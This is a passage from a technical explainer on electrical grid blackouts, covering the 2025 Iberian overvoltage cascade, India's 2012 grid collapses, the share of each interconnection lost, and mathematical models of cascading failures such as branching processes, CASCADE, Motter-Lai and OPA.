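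The day was mild and sunny. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation and that only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south, where most of the solar power was. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated about 0.63 times a second, mainly in Spain and Portugal. Investigators traced this oscillation to the electronic converters of generators in one part of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, there was a slower, familiar oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe, which repeated about once every five seconds.

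Operators responded to both oscillations in the standard way. They reconnected spare lines to tie the grid together more firmly, reduced exports to France, and switched the direct-current link to France to constant-power mode. The oscillations died down. But each reconnected line added reactive power and lightened the load on the others, and the lower exports reduced the currents further. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) finds that the 11 reconnected lines improved damping but worsened the overvoltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

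Nothing looked alarming at 12:32, as the oscillations had stopped and voltages on the 400-kV grid were below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, but its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of 5 kV or less between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which many generators could disconnect.

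### How each disconnection led to the next

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the trade journal Modern Power Systems give the sequence from the panel's reports:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller ones lose another 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
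| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20.5 | The alternating-current link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses |

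The first step was a reduction in plant output, not a failure. When a plant with a fixed power factor produces less real power, it also absorbs less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, a reduction of 500 MW removes about 100 MVAr of absorption. As absorption fell, the voltage rose. Rooftop solar panels seem to have begun disconnecting to protect themselves, which made demand on the local networks appear to grow.

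Near Granada, the relay that tripped was on the 220-kV side of a transformer. The voltage on the 400-kV side was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. A transformer's voltage ratio adjusts only in slow steps, so the voltage on the plants' side can cross a relay's threshold while the grid's voltage is still within limits. The plants there had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage on the rest of the grid.

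Albustami and Taha reduce the next step to one ratio. If a plant was absorbing reactive power Q when it tripped, its effect on a relay at another plant is

K = S·Q / (n·h)

Here S is the rise in grid voltage near the second plant for each megavar lost, n is the ratio of the transformer in front of the relay, and h is the relay's remaining margin before it trips. A relay with no time delay trips when K reaches 1. If S is 0.02 kV per megavar, an invented figure, losing the 165 MVAr from Granada raises the grid voltage by 3.3 kV, or about 1.8 kV behind a 400/220-kV transformer. A relay with a margin of 1.5 kV then has a K of 1.2 and trips. With a margin of 5 kV, K is 0.36 and the relay does not trip, but its margin falls to 3.2 kV, and two more losses of the same size would trip it.

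Each plant's disconnection added to this by leaving some lines more lightly loaded, which made them produce more reactive power. Poor settings on many relays also contributed. The panel found some with thresholds below the required voltage, and some that tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a brief peak pass.

Much remains unknown about individual trips. The panel's first report could not explain the two trips at Badajoz, and it said that getting good data from Spanish companies was very difficult. The engineer Miguel de Simón Martín, in a reaction published in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, notes that some generator owners told the panel they kept no record of such events. The general mechanism is better established, because measurements show that the voltage rose with each trip, and the panel's simulations indicate that a larger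 reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### A defence against the wrong failure

By 12:33:18 Spain had lost a little over 2,500 MW of generation. Europe's fast reserve covers a loss of 3,000 MW, so the grid should have survived if the shortage of power had been the only problem. But the voltage was still rising and plants were still disconnecting. The frequency in Spain and Portugal fell, and load shedding began.

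The relays worked as designed, disconnecting pumps and then customers in both countries, in line with the European emergency code. The panel concluded that this could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". Most loads contain motors and absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them removes that absorption and reduces the current in the lines that supplied them. Bialek therefore counts load shedding among the causes of the further rise in voltage. The same effect would have helped around Cleveland in 2003, where the voltage was too low.

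| | Overload cascade (2003, 2006) | Overvoltage cascade (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines beforehand | Heavily loaded | Lightly loaded in important places |
| Effect of each trip on the equipment that remains | More current | Less absorption of reactive power, so higher voltage |
| Effect of reconnecting a spare line | Usually relieves the others | Adds reactive power |
| Effect of cutting off customers | Relieves lines and supports the voltage | Raises the voltage further |

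Load shedding cannot be called the cause of the collapse, because Spain and Portugal were already falling out of step in the second when it started, and overvoltages were already widespread. The panel also simulated a grid with more inertia and found that it would have lost synchronism anyway. Albustami and Taha report from the panel's findings that manual switching could not have helped in the final 38 seconds. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically within a fraction of a second could have limited the rise in voltage.

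The voltage in Spain stayed above 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report that *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reprints. The official rules for grading incidents count a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this one was too brief to qualify.

Relays that detect a loss of synchronism opened the alternating-current lines at the French border, which limited the damage beyond it. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant tripped, while the rest of the continent was almost unaffected. The separation did not help Spain and Portugal, because the cause of the collapse was on their side of the border. The direct-current link kept sending power to France for another two seconds because operators had set it to constant power half an hour earlier, so it could not respond to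 the shortage.

The peninsula can lose its connection to France without blacking out, as it did on 24 July 2021. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, reports that some customers lost supply that day and that the incident ranked at level two, one level below a blackout. The separated grid still had generators that could stay connected in 2021, but in 2025 its generators were tripping because of their own voltage, and load shedding would not have kept them running.

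The panel recommends defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency, automatic switching of shunt reactors, and wind and solar plants that control voltage themselves. It also recommends more selective load shedding, because a local network with many solar panels may be supplying power when a relay disconnects it. The panel cannot enforce these recommendations. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

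### Restarting a dead grid

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, the entire national load of each according to Digital Substation. Restarting a grid with no voltage in 2025 was harder than rejoining the islands that were still running in 2006, because most power plants need outside electricity to start.

Operators restored power both from outside the peninsula and from within it. Power came in over the lines from France and Morocco, whose grids had kept running because their links to Spain had disconnected. Inside the peninsula, a few plants could perform a black start, which means starting without outside supply and then energising a small island of the grid around them. Several of these attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from a neighbouring zone. Solar plants that operators could not control made some islands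 hard to balance, and voice communications failed at some generators and local network companies.

Portugal's grid was resynchronized with the continental grid at 18:36, and its operator had restored the whole transmission grid by 00:22, roughly 12 hours after the blackout began. Spain's took until about 04:00, or roughly 16 hours. Many customers had power back much sooner.

### Who was responsible

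The 2025 blackout immediately started a dispute over Spain's heavy reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the left-wing government and some experts denied that these policies had exposed the grid to failure.

The panel names no single cause and assigns no liability. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said when the report appeared that the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. The findings mostly support this. Wind and solar plants made the voltage less stable, but they were running in the mode that Spanish rules prescribed. Conventional plants had to help control the voltage, and several met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time, though the panel did not rule that they had broken the rules. The rules did not say how quickly these plants had to respond, and the plants faced no financial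 penalty for falling short.

Portugal, like Spain, has a high share of wind and solar power, but it requires those plants to help control voltage. Bialek argues that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own and lost power because of Spain. He traces the underlying fault to Spain's emphasis on building renewables quickly without adapting the controls. On this view, the growth of renewables contributed to the blackout but did not make it inevitable. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, likewise finds nothing that inherently prevents a grid dominated by renewables from running safely.

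The power companies blame the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica. A review sponsored by the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa and conducted by EPRI, an American research institute, found that fewer large conventional generators with voltage control were online than at any other time in recent years. EPRI also questioned whether Red Eléctrica had kept to its own minimum. The panel's earlier findings lend this some support. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that a unit in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

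Each of these parties has an interest at stake. Iberdrola and Endesa own plants whose performance the panel criticised. ENTSO-E is an association of grid operators, and its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists an expert from Red Eléctrica among the panel's members, although the two chairs came from Austria and Hungary. According to Bialek, Spain's markets and competition regulator opened proceedings in April 2026 against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements, and against power companies over alleged "serious" ones.

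## The interconnection as a ceiling in India in 2012, and how much of each grid was lost

India's grid collapsed on July 30, 2012, and again the next day. The northern region lost about 36,000 MW of demand in the first collapse, and three regions together lost about 48,000 MW in the second. The interconnection was almost the same size on both days, and the same line started both collapses, so comparing them is an unusually good way to check whether a grid's ceiling determines how much of it fails.

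### Four regions in step and one apart

India has five regional grids, which it used to run separately. *Development of National Grid* (2013), by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Energy, describes how engineers joined them to carry power from regions rich in coal and rivers to regions short of both. The eastern and north-eastern grids have run synchronously since 1992. The western grid joined them in 2003 and the northern grid in 2006. By 2012 these four formed one synchronous interconnection with a demand of 75,000 to 80,000 MW. The southern grid, with a demand of about 30,000 MW, had only direct-current links to the others, with a capacity of 4,000 MW.

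The monsoon had failed in the north that July and demand there was high, while rain in the west had reduced demand. At 02:30 on 30 July the north was importing about 5,800 MW. The grid operator's *Report on the Grid Disturbance on 30th July 2012* (2012) shows 3,123 MW flowing from the eastern region into the north, compared with 1,192 MW scheduled, and 2,654 MW flowing from west to east, although 278 MW was scheduled to flow the other way.

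States drew more power than scheduled because it was cheap. The charge for departing from a schedule depended on the frequency and was small near 50 Hz, according to the power ministry's Enquiry Committee (2012). The frequency that night was 49.68 Hz, which was within the permitted range and could not indicate that too much of the power was going to one region.

### The first collapse

Only one strong alternating-current line still joined the western and northern regions directly, a 400-kV line from Bina through Gwalior to Agra. Crews had taken its second circuit out of service on 28 July for an upgrade. Another 400-kV line was out because of insulator trouble, and two weaker lines had tripped or failed within the previous twelve hours. Operators had also switched off many lines elsewhere to keep the voltage down, and these lines account for more than half of the 48 entries in the Enquiry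 Committee's list of major lines out of service.

The regional control centres told the northern states to cut demand and the western ones to cut generation. The states logged cuts, but the flow hardly changed. The operators of the Sipat power station in the west refused to reduce its output because a new unit there was about to enter commercial service.

At 02:33:11.9 a zone 3 relay tripped the line between Bina and Gwalior, although there was no short circuit. The line was carrying about 1,450 MW, which was within its thermal limit but twice the level at which it starts to absorb more reactive power than it produces. Its voltage had sagged to 374 kV. At that load and voltage, the apparent impedance was about 97 ohms, low enough for the relay to respond as it would to a distant fault, as had happened on the Sammis-Star line in Ohio.

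The north could still draw power from the west by a longer route through the eastern region. Whether it could stay in step that way depended on an angle. Power flows along an alternating-current line because the generators at the sending end run slightly ahead of those at the receiving end. If the voltage at both ends is V, the power is roughly

P = (V² / X) × sin δ

where δ is the angle by which the sending end leads and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, which grows with length. The sine cannot exceed 1, so every route has a maximum.

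The Enquiry Committee simulated a simplified case with two generators joined by a short line carrying 800 MW and a long one carrying 400 MW. Both lines span the same angle, δ. If the short line trips, the long one has to carry all 1,200 MW, three times its earlier load, so sin δ has to triple. If δ was already above about 19 degrees, no angle is large enough and the two sides fall out of step. In the simulation this took about 2.3 seconds.

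In the real grid it took a little longer. The northern generators slowed down relative to the others, and the voltage collapsed near the electrical midpoint between the two groups, on the border between the eastern and northern regions. On the lines at Patna, the voltage to ground fell to about 40 kV, from a normal 230 kV, while the current reached 2,750 amperes. The apparent impedance was therefore about 15 ohms, low enough to resemble a nearby short circuit. By 02:33:15.5, less than four seconds after the first trip, relays had opened the last alternating-current lines into the north.

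Direct-current links were still delivering about 1,400 MW, so the north had lost at most 4,367 MW, or 11% of its demand. It had relays to shed about 10,000 MW automatically, but they shed very little, and within seven seconds the frequency was below 47.5 Hz, where most generators disconnect. The Enquiry Committee believed that the grid could have survived if the relays had operated. Load shedding had saved western Europe's grid in 2006, though the shortfall there was only about 5%.

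The power ministry's top official later told the Standing Committee on Energy, "Nothing happened in ten years. I think everybody was complacent." The official said an audit would show which relays had been out of service or bypassed.

### The second collapse

Operators had restored the north by 16:00 on 30 July, but the grid was in much the same condition as before the blackout. One circuit through Gwalior was again the only strong direct link with the west. Nine northern generating units, including four nuclear reactors, were still off because of the first blackout. By 08:00 on the 31st, repeated faults had put two more 400-kV lines between the regions out of service.

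The states also went on overdrawing. At 12:45 the northern control centre warned Haryana that the grid was at risk unless the state cut back. Just before 13:00 Haryana was still taking 1,270 MW more than its schedule, and Rajasthan was taking 762 MW more.

Stronger measures existed, but nobody used them. The national control centre had not lowered the official limit on transfers between the regions. Its officials told the Enquiry Committee that a new limit needed specialist studies, which operators could not do in real time, and that the rules prevented them from charging extra for congestion caused by an unplanned outage. The committee found that the restriction on charging came from a procedure the centre had written itself and the regulator had approved, not from the regulations. The centre reduced the limits only after the second collapse.

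| Time on 31 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:50 | A 250 MW generating unit trips at Suratgarh in Rajasthan |
| 12:57 and 12:59 | Two 220-kV lines from the west trip on overload, after their flows rise from about 100 MW to nearly 300 MW each |
| 13:00:13 | The Bina-Gwalior line trips on zone 3, again without a fault |
| 13:00:20 | The western region separates from the other three |
| 13:01:29 | The northern, eastern and north-eastern regions have collapsed |

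The Bina-Gwalior line was carrying less power than the day before, but more reactive power. Its voltage was lower, at 362 kV, and its apparent impedance was about 105 ohms. According to the grid operator's report, similar unexpected relay trips had led to blackouts in 2007 and 2010, and operators could do so little in those ten minutes because the northern states would have had to shed at least 100 MW to take 10 MW off one of the two 220-kV lines.

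Power for the north again took the long route through the east, and the generators again fell out of step. This time the electrical midpoint was inside the eastern region, close to its western edge. Relays opened the lines there, so most of the eastern region stayed connected to the north. One of the two circuits from Rourkela to Jamshedpur, on the route between west and east, was out of service because of a damaged lightning arrester. The outage may have helped move the midpoint westward, though neither investigation tested this.

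The three regions now formed an island with a demand of about 48,000 MW and a shortfall of 3,912 MW, or 8%. This was a smaller proportion than the north had lost the day before, and the island lasted longer. Its frequency fell to 48.12 Hz and stayed there for about a minute. Its relays could in principle have shed 11,620 MW, nearly three times the shortfall, but they again shed too little. At 13:01:12 the frequency started to fall again, possibly because another generator had tripped, and 17 seconds later the island had blacked out.

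### What kept its supply

The western region had been exporting heavily, so its frequency rose to 51.4 Hz when the lines opened. About 2,000 MW of its generation tripped, which happened to bring the frequency down to about 51 Hz. The grid code required generators to use governors, which should have reduced output smoothly, but the Enquiry Committee saw no evidence that they had acted on either day. According to the grid operator's report, any further rise could have tripped more generators and blacked out the surviving areas too.

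The southern grid lost about 2,000 MW, or 7% or 8% of its demand, when the direct-current link from the eastern region stopped delivering. Its frequency dropped from 50.06 to 48.88 Hz. Load shedding worked there and cut 984 MW of demand. A second direct-current link, from the western region, automatically raised its delivery from 880 to 1,100 MW. Most southern customers noticed nothing. The southern generators had never shared a frequency with those in the north, so the two groups could not fall out of step with each other.

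Lai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Investigation on July 2012 Indian Blackout*, simulated what would have happened if direct-current links had also separated the other regions. When they raised northern demand by 5%, the northern generators fell out of step in either design, but with direct current the western frequency barely moved. After a brief short circuit in the north, however, the grid with alternating-current links returned to 50 Hz within seconds, while with direct-current links the northern frequency was still low a minute and a half later. The model reduced each region to one load and a few generators, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't measure its size.

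A few places inside the collapsed regions kept power. In Kolkata, the local utility, CESC, separated from the grid and kept supplying about 900 MW of demand, according to a ministerial answer in the Lok Sabha's *Faults in Power Grids* (2012). The city had had a scheme for this since before 2002. A small part of Assam and several industrial sites with their own power plants also kept power. Two of Delhi's power stations formed islands on both days, but the islands later collapsed because generation and load did not match. The one around Badarpur lasted more than four hours on 30 July.

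The areas that kept power made the restart easier. Kolkata's island was sending power to nearby Howrah within 20 minutes of the second collapse. Engineers also bypassed the converters of one direct-current link so that power from the south could flow directly into Odisha, in the eastern region.

### How many people lost power

News reports and academic papers often say, without a clear basis, that the second blackout affected more than 600 million people, which would make it the largest in history. Lai and colleagues give "over 600 million", 620 million and "over 700 million" in the same paper. They credit the 620 million to a newspaper and explain none of the figures. The official investigations measured the blackout in megawatts, not in people affected.

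The number seems to be the population of the affected states. India's 2011 census counted roughly 680 million people in the 21 states and one territory where the grid failed. But the same census found that about a third of Indian households did not use electricity for lighting, and in Bihar more than four-fifths did not. Just before the second collapse, Bihar's more than 100 million people were drawing 1,295 MW, or about 12 watts per person.

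The 48,000 MW lost across the whole blackout comes to 77 watts for each of the 620 million people counted as affected, compared with more than 1,200 watts each in 2003. Many of the people counted therefore had no supply to lose, and based on the census figures they may have been nearly half of the total. Some of those with a connection would have been without power anyway, because the north was already 8.5% short of its peak demand that month and was rationing electricity.

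Even half of 600 million would be several times the number who lost power in 2003, but megawatts are a safer basis for comparing the events.

### The share of each grid that was lost

For each event, the table divides the demand lost by the demand on the whole synchronous interconnection just beforehand.

| Event | Demand lost (MW) | Demand on the interconnection (MW) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
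| North America, 14 August 2003 | 61,800 | about 620,000 | about 10% |
| Continental Europe, 4 November 2006 | about 17,000 | about 274,100 | 6% |
| India, 30 July 2012 | 36,000 | 79,902 | 45% |
| India, 31 July 2012 | 48,000 | 76,403 | 63% |
| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | 31,538 | probably above 274,100 | probably below 12% |

The figures in the third column vary in quality. The 2003 figure comes from the published estimate that the cascade cut off about a tenth of the Eastern Interconnection's load, so it isn't an independent check on that share. The 2006 figure is the generation just before the split in the areas that became the three islands, 182,700 + 62,300 + 29,100 MW, which is close to demand.

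The total for India's interconnection is the sum of its four regions. On 31 July that was 33,945 MW in the north, 13,179 in the east, 28,053 in the west and 1,226 in the north-east. The official total for 30 July uses the same western figure, which looks like a copying error. Adding up the western states instead gives about 25,800 MW for the west and 77,700 MW for the interconnection, which raises the share lost to 46%. The grid operator's report also puts northern demand on 30 July at about 38,000 MW instead of 36,000, which would raise the share to 49%. For 31 July, the report's summary gives a rounded total of 73,000 MW, which makes the share 66%.

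The 2025 row is the weakest because it divides that year's loss, 25,638 MW in Spain plus 5,900 MW in Portugal, by the 2006 figure for the whole grid. That figure is a cautious minimum, as the continental grid has since expanded to include Turkey, Ukraine and the Baltic states.

These uncertainties do not change the overall pattern. The largest loss in megawatts, in 2003, was about a tenth of its interconnection, while the two Indian collapses took about half and nearly two-thirds of theirs. The Eastern Interconnection was about eight times the size of the Indian one but lost 1.3 times as much as India did on 31 July. Five blackouts are too few to establish a general relationship, and these five are famous because they were large. Still, if losses had scaled with the size of the interconnection, the 2003 loss would have been several times greater.

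### Grids that went completely dark

Spain and Portugal each lost all of their mainland demand in 2025, but most of the larger interconnection they belong to stayed on. Blackouts have covered all or nearly all of some smaller interconnections. Cuba's grid has no links to any other, and on 18 October 2024 all of it went dark after the country's largest power plant failed. Pakistan's main grid runs on its own frequency, and on 23 January 2023 a disturbance in the south blacked out almost the entire country.

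Bangladesh is a harder case for the idea of a ceiling. On 1 November 2014, a direct-current station importing power from India tripped, and Bangladesh lost roughly a tenth of its supply. The whole national grid then collapsed, although southern India had survived a proportionally similar loss two years earlier. A direct-current link can't guarantee that a small grid will cope if the link stops delivering power.

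### Did the ceiling set the size?

The second premise of the argument was that the interconnection is the hard ceiling on a blackout's size. This was nearly right in India. The southern grid, the only one of the five outside the interconnection, came through with a limited loss, but it still shed 984 MW of customer load because of a failure inside the interconnection. The premise therefore holds as long as neighbouring grids can survive losing what they import from the interconnection.

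The ceiling did not determine how much was lost. It was slightly lower on 31 July than on 30 July, but the blackout's footprint was a third larger, mainly because the grid broke in a different place. On the first day the break followed the eastern border of the northern region. On the second it ran through the eastern region near its far side, which put two more regions on the side that was short of power. Because load shedding then failed, a shortage of 8% to 11% on that side became a total loss. A somewhat higher frequency in the west might have added another 28,000 MW to the loss and extended the blackout to the entire interconnection.

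At the end of 2013, India joined the southern grid to the other four with an alternating-current line between Solapur and Raichur. This removed the boundary that had protected the south in 2012. It also raised the ceiling on the size of a blackout, because it made the interconnection about 40% larger at 2012 levels of demand.

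## Mathematical models of how cascades grow

In India, trips of the same line led to two blackouts of different sizes. Investigators could explain both afterwards, but two blackouts are too few to tell how often such a trip would do no harm or black out the whole grid. Researchers estimate those odds with models that generate thousands of cascades, and they check the models against records of ordinary line failures, most of which cut off no customers.

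### Counting failures and ignoring the grid

The simplest model, the branching process, tracks how many components have failed but not which ones. An initial failure causes a random number of further failures, each of these causes more in the same way, and the cascade ends when a generation of failures causes none. The propagation rate, λ, is the average number of failures that one failure directly causes.

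With λ at 0.5, a single failure leads on average to half a failure in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. The expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. That comes to 2 failures for a λ of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. At 1 and above, the sum grows without limit.

The average is a poor guide to rare large cascades, for which we need the whole distribution. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, assume that the number of direct further failures follows a Poisson distribution. This is a good approximation when each failure has a small chance of bringing down each of many other components. The chance that a cascade totals n failures is then

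P(n) = e^(−λn) · (λn)^(n−1) / n!

The formula comes from a short argument. In a cascade of n failures, only the first has an outside cause, so together the n failures must cause the other n − 1. The number they cause is Poisson with mean λn, and the chance that it equals n − 1 is e^(−λn) · (λn)^(n−1) / (n−1)!. A counting argument shows that exactly one in n of the possible orders of events keeps the cascade going until the nth failure. In the rest it dies out sooner, so this chance must be divided by n, which gives the formula.

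| λ | Average total | Stops at the first failure | 10 or more failures | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1.4% | less than 1 in 10 billion | practically never |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 19% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 1 | no finite average | 37% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.2 | no finite average | 30% | 41% | 32% | 31% |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 1 hardly changes the chance that a cascade stops at once, but it makes a cascade of 1,000 failures about 2,500 times more likely. For large n, the formula is close to

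P(n) ≈ n^(−1.5) · e^(−n/n₀) / (λ√(2π)), where 1/n₀ = λ − 1 − ln λ

The first factor falls slowly as n grows. The second is an exponential that cuts the distribution off once n is well past n₀. This cutoff size is about 5 failures when λ is 0.5, 187 when it is 0.9 and 20,000 when it is 0.99. When λ is exactly 1, 1/n₀ is zero, so the exponential equals 1 and only the power law remains. The chance of exceeding a given size then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that size, so the tail exponent α is 0.5, and exceeding a size ten times larger is only about three times rarer.

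When λ is above 1, some cascades never die out. The chance s of this satisfies 1 − s = e^(−λs), because a cascade ends only if all its branches end. For a λ of 1.2, s is 31%. Nearly all the other cascades stay small, and only 0.2% of all cascades stop by themselves after reaching 100 failures. On a real grid, a cascade that would never die out in the model continues until too few working components remain to sustain it. Almost all cascades are therefore either small or enormous.

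### What line records show about λ

In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (2015), Dobson, Carreras and colleagues measured λ from 14 years of records at a North American utility, covering 10,942 automatic outages on 614 lines. They grouped the outages into cascades and generations by timing alone. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, since operators usually finish responding within an hour, and a gap of more than a minute started a new generation. This produced 6,687 cascades, of which 84% had only one generation. Over the whole record, λ was 0.28.

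Ren and Dobson had earlier used the same method on a grid of about 200 lines. Of its 396 outages, 296 came at the start of a cascade and 100 came later, which makes λ about 0.25. A branching process with this λ reproduced the distribution of cascade sizes reasonably well. However, the estimate leaves out the most extreme episode in nine years, two days of electrical flashovers with about 260 outages, because the records gave no times for those outages.

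Both values are far below 1. If λ really stayed at 0.28 throughout a cascade, a single failure would grow to 20 only about once in two million times, and nothing like the 2003 blackout should ever happen. But the counts that Dobson and colleagues published for each generation show that λ does not stay constant:

| Generation | Outages | Outages in the next generation for each one in this |
|---|---|---|
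| Initial | 7,911 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1,347 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 497 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 272 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 90 | 0.70 |

The first ratio is low because the N-1 criterion leaves a margin for the first loss. A cascade already under way has used up that margin. The overall ratio of 0.28 mostly reflects first steps, which are by far the most common. If λ were constant at 0.28, the fifth generation would have about 14 outages, but the record has 114.

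Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, describes the same rise with a single number. In this utility's data, the chance that a cascade has exactly k generations is close to

P(k) = k^(−s) / ζ(s)

where s is 3.02 and the zeta function ζ(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. On this curve, the chance of yet another generation is about 17% after the first, 38% after the second and 52% after the third. Cascades with ten or more generations make up 0.5% of the total. During storms, s drops to 2.2 and that share rises to 3.7%.

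There are at least two possible reasons for the rise. Each failure may weaken the grid and make the next more likely. Or the grid may have been in a bad state from the start on certain days, and only cascades from those days last long enough to reach the later generations. The counts alone aren't enough to separate the two, and both probably contribute.

It is also uncertain how many of the later outages were related to the earlier ones. To check this, Dobson and colleagues kept the outages but gave them random times, and λ fell from 0.28 to 0.08. They estimated that only about 6% of the outages after the first in each cascade were coincidences. Weather is a bigger difficulty. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) reports a λ of 0.55 in cascades with a weather-related outage and 0.13 in the rest. When a storm brings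 down several lines within an hour, that may be a common-cause failure and not a cascade. The classification also exaggerates the contrast, because a single weather-related outage puts a cascade in the first group and long cascades have more chances to include one.

A λ measured this way is the average number of failures that follow each failure, including some that the earlier failure did not cause. The same problem would arise in measuring λ by counting errors in a network of AI agents that share a model.

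### Deriving λ from how heavily a grid is loaded

A branching process takes λ as given. The CASCADE model, which Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe along with several others, derives it from the load on the components. It has four rules:

1. Each of n identical components starts with a random load, anywhere between a minimum and a maximum.
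2. A disturbance adds a small amount D to the load of every component.
3. Any component whose load exceeds its limit fails, and adds an amount Δ to the load of every other component.
4. Rule 3 repeats until no more components fail.

A failure therefore brings down every component that was within Δ of its limit. If the loads range evenly over an interval of width w, the average number of such components is

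λ = nΔ / w

In the published example, there are 1,000 components with a limit of 1, and D and Δ are both 0.0004. The maximum initial load is also 1. Raising the minimum squeezes the loads into a narrower range near the limit:

| Range of initial loads | Average load | λ | Chance that nothing fails | Larger cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Exponentially rare |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Follow a power law over a wide range of sizes |
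| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail 80% of the time |

So the risk does not rise in proportion to the load. It stays low up to a critical point, at an average load of 0.8 here, and then climbs steeply. The model also has an exact formula for the chance that r components fail. With d = D/w and p = Δ/w, and as long as d + np is no more than 1, it is

P(r) = C(n, r) · d · (d + rp)^(r−1) · (1 − d − rp)^(n−r)

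where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r components from n. For a large n and small d and p, this approaches the distribution of a branching process that starts with a random number of failures.

The approximation becomes less accurate when a cascade covers much of the network. Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, proved that at the critical point, the chance of losing exactly half the components is about 1.4 times what the branching process predicts. They also found that the power law has a narrower range if the surviving lines share the whole load equally, so that each new failure adds more load than the last. It then generally holds only for cascades much smaller than the square root of the number of lines, or well under 100 failures on a grid of 10,000 lines.

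Real lines are not identical, and a failed line does not burden all the others equally. *Scale-Free Cascading Failures* (Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou, 2024) describes CASCADE as too simplistic to credibly explain why large blackouts are so common. CASCADE does show that shared load and fixed limits alone can produce a critical point.

### Load that moves along a network

In 2002, Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai proposed a model in which the components are nodes in a network. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that run through it. Its capacity is its initial load plus a fixed percentage of that load, called the tolerance. When a node fails, its traffic moves to the next-shortest paths, and any node that is now over capacity fails too. For example, if two nodes each carry half the traffic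 between two regions, losing one doubles the load on the other, which fails unless the tolerance is at least 100%.

The model sends load along shortest paths, which electricity doesn't follow. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, compared it with simulations that use the laws of power flow and found similar patterns of cascade size in both. The choice of model mattered less than how much spare capacity the lines had, how the network was laid out, and whether overloaded lines failed all at once or one at a time.

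The researchers also used their power-flow simulations to test the N-1 criterion. They gave each line just enough capacity to survive the loss of any other single line, then removed two lines at random. Only about 3% of these double failures overloaded anything else. But in a model of the western US grid, a cascade that did start had a large chance of reaching a significant part of the system. The typical largest cascades took out about 40% of all lines if overloaded lines failed together, and 6% if they failed one at a time. The order matters because a line that trips early can relieve another that was about to trip. These results suggest that the N-1 criterion makes cascades much rarer but does not by itself rule out very large ones. Cascade sizes followed something like a power law, with no gap between small and huge cascades, only when every line could carry about twice its normal load.

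### OPA and a grid that changes over the years

The OPA model takes its name from the institutions that built it: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research consortium PSERC and the University of Alaska. It combines cascades that last minutes or hours with changes to the grid over years. Each simulated cascade goes through these steps:

1. One or more lines fail at random.
2. An optimisation routine changes the output of the generators to meet demand within the limits of the remaining lines. It cuts off customers only if it has to.
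3. Each line that reached its limit in step 2 trips with a set probability.
4. If any line tripped, the model returns to step 2. If none did, the cascade is over, and the demand cut off is the size of the blackout.

Demand then grows slightly, at roughly 2% a year. If there was a blackout, the model raises the limits of the lines involved, as engineers would. It adds generating capacity when the spare margin gets too small.

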